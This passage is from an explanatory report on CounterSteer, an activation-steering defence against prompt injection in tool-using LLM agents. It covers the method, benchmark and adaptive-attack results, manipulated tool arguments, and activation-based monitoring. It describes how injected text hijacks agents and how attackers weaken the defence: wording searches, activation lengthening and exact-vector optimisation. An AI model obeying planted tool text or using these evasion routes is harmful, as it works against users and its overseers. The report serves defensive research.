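3. Rank the candidate directions by two measures. One is how similar the direction is when computed from separate parts of the data. The other is how well it distinguishes obeying from resisting at a level of forcefulness left out of the fit.
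4. Test whether the direction controls the behaviour. On new attacks, subtracting it must make the model obey less often and adding it must make the model obey more often. The model must keep doing its job in both cases.
5. Recompute the vector from the larger set of examples, then search for a strength that stops attacks at an acceptable cost to harmless tasks.

The fourth step tests whether the vector causes the model to follow planted text. Adding the vector raised how often the model did so from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Random vectors of the same size never made attacks more successful, so the increase wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model. Gemma-4-31B already followed the planted text every time, so the check could only test for a decrease.

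Two directions passed the observational tests but failed this one. The first, which Russinovich calls a "prohibition" direction, separated new attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. He concludes that it reflects the model's decision but does not influence it. The second measures whether text seems to come from the user or from a tool. Steering along it made attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeed less often but made no difference on Qwen3-30B.

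A gate or feedback controller built on the prohibition direction would have measured accurately but been unable to steer the model. This failure differs from a reversed control direction, and changing the steering strength would not fix it. Designers can avoid it by choosing the measuring and steering directions separately and testing each for its own purpose.

A vector that scores poorly in the screening can still work. The direction of GLM-4.5-Air's vector varied a lot between parts of the data, with a similarity of 0.31 to 0.33 against a guideline of 0.70, yet it passed the causal check and worked well on new attacks.

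### Results on fixed attacks

The first test used attacks held out from fitting and tuning. The second was AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel planning. The percentages are attack success rates without and with CounterSteer. The last column gives the model's AgentDojo score on harmless tasks as a share of its score without the defence.

| Model | New attacks | AgentDojo attacks | Harmless-task score retained |
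|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–14% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–4% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 93% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 2% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 4% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

Ranges cover several sets of attacks. Russinovich also checked that the models hadn't simply stopped acting, which would have made the success rates meaningless.

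On gpt-oss-20b, the AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded against CounterSteer all came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. None of the other 141 attacks succeeded, compared with 39% without the defence. CounterSteer isn't meant to stop an agent from obeying text that the user has told it to obey, so another part of the system has to check whether that text is trustworthy.

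The harmless-task figures somewhat overstate how well the model performs with steering. The 94% for gpt-oss-20b is the score after converting unusual spaces and dashes in the model's output to ordinary ones; without that conversion, it is 85%. Performance also suffers more when the model has to reason about the steered text. With test questions placed inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b's maths score didn't change, but its score fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 15.2 points on following detailed instructions.

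Much of the drop in performance on harmless tasks seems to come from the size of the steering vector. Two random vectors of the same size reduced performance on these tasks more than CounterSteer's vector did, so a more accurate direction might not help much.

### Results against stronger attackers

Russinovich then gave the attackers more information and more attempts. Except where the table names another model, these tests used gpt-oss-20b:

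| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of texts that won a public attack contest | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| The same, on Qwen3-30B | 117 of 1,537 | 0 of 1,537 |
| AutoDojo, six rounds of rewriting | 67% | 17.5% |
| The same, on Qwen3-30B | 73% | 19% |
| The same, on Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 31% |
| Automated optimisation, using a rebuilt copy of the vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
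| Automated optimisation, using the exact vector and strength | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

The contest result of 0 out of 2,052 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the texts had been written for other models, and only 128 of them worked on gpt-oss-20b without a defence. CounterSteer stopped all 128, which is still a good result, but the attackers had never seen CounterSteer.

AutoDojo is a harder test because it rewrites the planted text in response to the defended agent's behaviour. CounterSteer cut AutoDojo's success rate by about three-quarters on the two models tested most thoroughly. With CounterSteer in place on gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 percentage points, though more rounds might add more.

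On Llama-3.1-8B, however, CounterSteer barely helped against AutoDojo, cutting the attack's success rate by less than a fifth from an undefended 38%. That rate left plenty of room for improvement, though Russinovich considers it too low to compare defences, partly because the model completes only about a quarter of the harmless tasks. This model also received the smallest push, at 5 standard deviations compared with about 8 on gpt-oss-20b and 12 on Qwen3-30B, but strengths aren't directly comparable between models.

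The exact-vector attack tests whether the defence relies on secrecy. The attacker had the model's weights, the steering vector and its strength, and succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. The attack also used only one optimisation method with a limited budget, so a stronger attack could succeed more often.

Another test targeted the step that restores the activation's length. Longer activations turn less, as in the worked example, and lengthening them by 25% made some attacks work again. The text Russinovich tried lengthened them by only about 1%. He didn't test text optimised to have a low projection onto v, which is a natural attack on this design. GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma-4-31B had no adaptive tests.

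The same experiments compare CounterSteer with two defences that depend on a detector. PromptGuard-2 is a classifier that removes suspicious text before the model reads it. AGRI uses a probe to detect a planted instruction and then supplies the opening of the model's reasoning. Each cell gives the attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, then against AutoDojo:

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
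|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 67% | 49% / 73% |
| CounterSteer | 9% / 17.5% | 7% / 19% |
| AGRI | 6% / 14% | 10% / 41% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 21% / 53% | 23% / 67% |

(CounterSteer's figure for fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b comes from a different run from the one in the earlier table.)

PromptGuard-2 seems to stop more than half of the fixed attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it stops hardly any of AutoDojo's attacks on Qwen3-30B. AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, but retained only 78% of the harmless-task score there. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did much worse than CounterSteer, with no measured drop in the harmless-task score.

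AGRI's probe often detected the attack and the system intervened, but the model still followed the planted text. An attacker can therefore defeat a gated defence without evading detection. Russinovich built this version of AGRI from its published specification, so the developers' own version might have performed better.

### Manipulated arguments in legitimate calls

In some attacks, the agent makes the tool call that the user wanted, but the attacker supplies one of its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. CounterSteer is much weaker against these attacks.

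Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack on each of 18 development cases. At least one wording succeeded in 13 cases with the defence and in all 18 without it. The same kind of search made the agent use the attacker's chosen tool in only 3 of 18 cases.

Individual attempts to manipulate an argument succeeded 30% of the time, down from 71%. If every attempt had the same 30% chance in every case, 24 attempts would almost always include a success, yet all 24 failed in five cases. The protection must therefore vary a lot between cases, so a developer who knew only the average would underestimate the defence's reliability on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

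This weakness looked much smaller under the fixed attacks. CounterSteer reduced the success rate of argument attacks hidden in web pages by 86% on gpt-oss-20b and 83% on Qwen3-30B. Those tests made only one attempt per case, so they couldn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by trying again.

Two other defences that don't change the model's weights did worse in the same search, failing in 17 and 18 cases. SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, failed in only 1. Its training included the same families of wording as the search, so this result doesn't show how it would handle new ones.

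### Where the model forms the decision

Russinovich's explanation is that the model decides whether to adopt the attacker's argument after it has read the tool result. He trained linear probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, using activations at different points. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful attack above a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

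| Where the probe reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| The planted text | 0.53 |
| The end of the prompt, before the answer | 0.45–0.53 |
| The point where the model writes the argument | 0.82–0.90 |

The model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its response. CounterSteer doesn't edit those generated tokens.

Steering the agent's generated tokens as well as the tool results didn't solve the problem. The wording search still defeated the defence in 11 of 18 cases when a fixed push was applied at every generated token, at the largest strength that left the agent able to work. On a separate set of 65 new attacks, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 when the steering covered only the tool results.

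The timing explanation is plausible but incomplete. A linear probe can miss information that the model represents nonlinearly, so the planted text could still influence the decision even when the probe scores near 0.5. The vector may also have been a poor match for some attacks. Argument attacks worded like the instructions used to fit the vector became 65% to 79% less successful, while plainer ones became only 34% less successful, which looks like ordinary distribution shift.

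Results on the other models also complicate the explanation. Steering only the tool results cut argument attacks from 81% to 2% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 96% to 4% on Gemma-4-31B. If these models also determine the argument during generation, changing how they process the text they are given must still influence what they generate. A wording search on both models would show whether the protection is real or the fixed attacks have again missed a weakness.

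### What a fixed vector can and cannot cover

CounterSteer resisted AutoDojo on two models, even though Le and Le's search for damaging rewordings made many fixed vectors ineffective. This is probably partly because overshooting does less harm with tool results. In the one-number example, a fixed push big enough to cancel the hostile shift overshot the target on ordinary inputs. A tool result has no comparable upper target, because the developer wants its text to have little authority over the agent. Reducing that authority more than necessary does limited harm as long as the agent can still use the information.

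Before restoring the length, CounterSteer moves the projection by about 8 standard deviations on gpt-oss-20b. If the fitted projections were roughly bell-shaped, tokens 3 standard deviations above the average would be rare, and even those would end up about 5 below it. A hostile input would have to shift the projection a long way to cancel that.

Restricting the edit to tool results also means that an input without one produces exactly the same output as it would without the edit. But the software around the model has to mark which text came from a tool, so the edit doesn't protect against an instruction that the user pastes into the chat from a poisoned web page.

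Feedback at the same place probably wouldn't have stopped the manipulated arguments. The probes found almost nothing in the planted text that predicted success, so a controller reading those activations would have had little to respond to. A controller acting when the model writes the argument would have a much better signal. It could also steer only then, which might allow stronger steering than was possible when every generated token was steered, though nobody has tested this on these attacks.

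The reading may be more useful for stopping the action than for steering it. A system could hold a tool call until a check on its arguments has finished, much as the buffering methods in the previous section hold back text. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with provenance controls, though he didn't test the combination. These controls accept an argument only if its value traces back to the user or to a source the user named.

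### How far developers rely on activation readings

Large developers already use activations for safety, mostly to monitor models. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which could make problems harder to catch by reading what they write.

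One way to read activations is to describe them in words and then convert the words back into activations, as Vitenko did to make his steering vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions usually capture the theme of the text but sometimes include false details, such as the name of a king whom the text doesn't mention.

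Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal check similar to CounterSteer's. A description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the description to say "mouse", converted the change into a steering vector and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The description therefore captured something that influences the model's writing, but a defence would need much more reliable control.

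OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation and a human response. A later layer can correct a probe's false alarm before anyone acts on it. A steering system that uses the same probe to decide when to steer changes the model's behaviour immediately, so it needs either more accurate readings or steering that does little harm when a reading is wrong.
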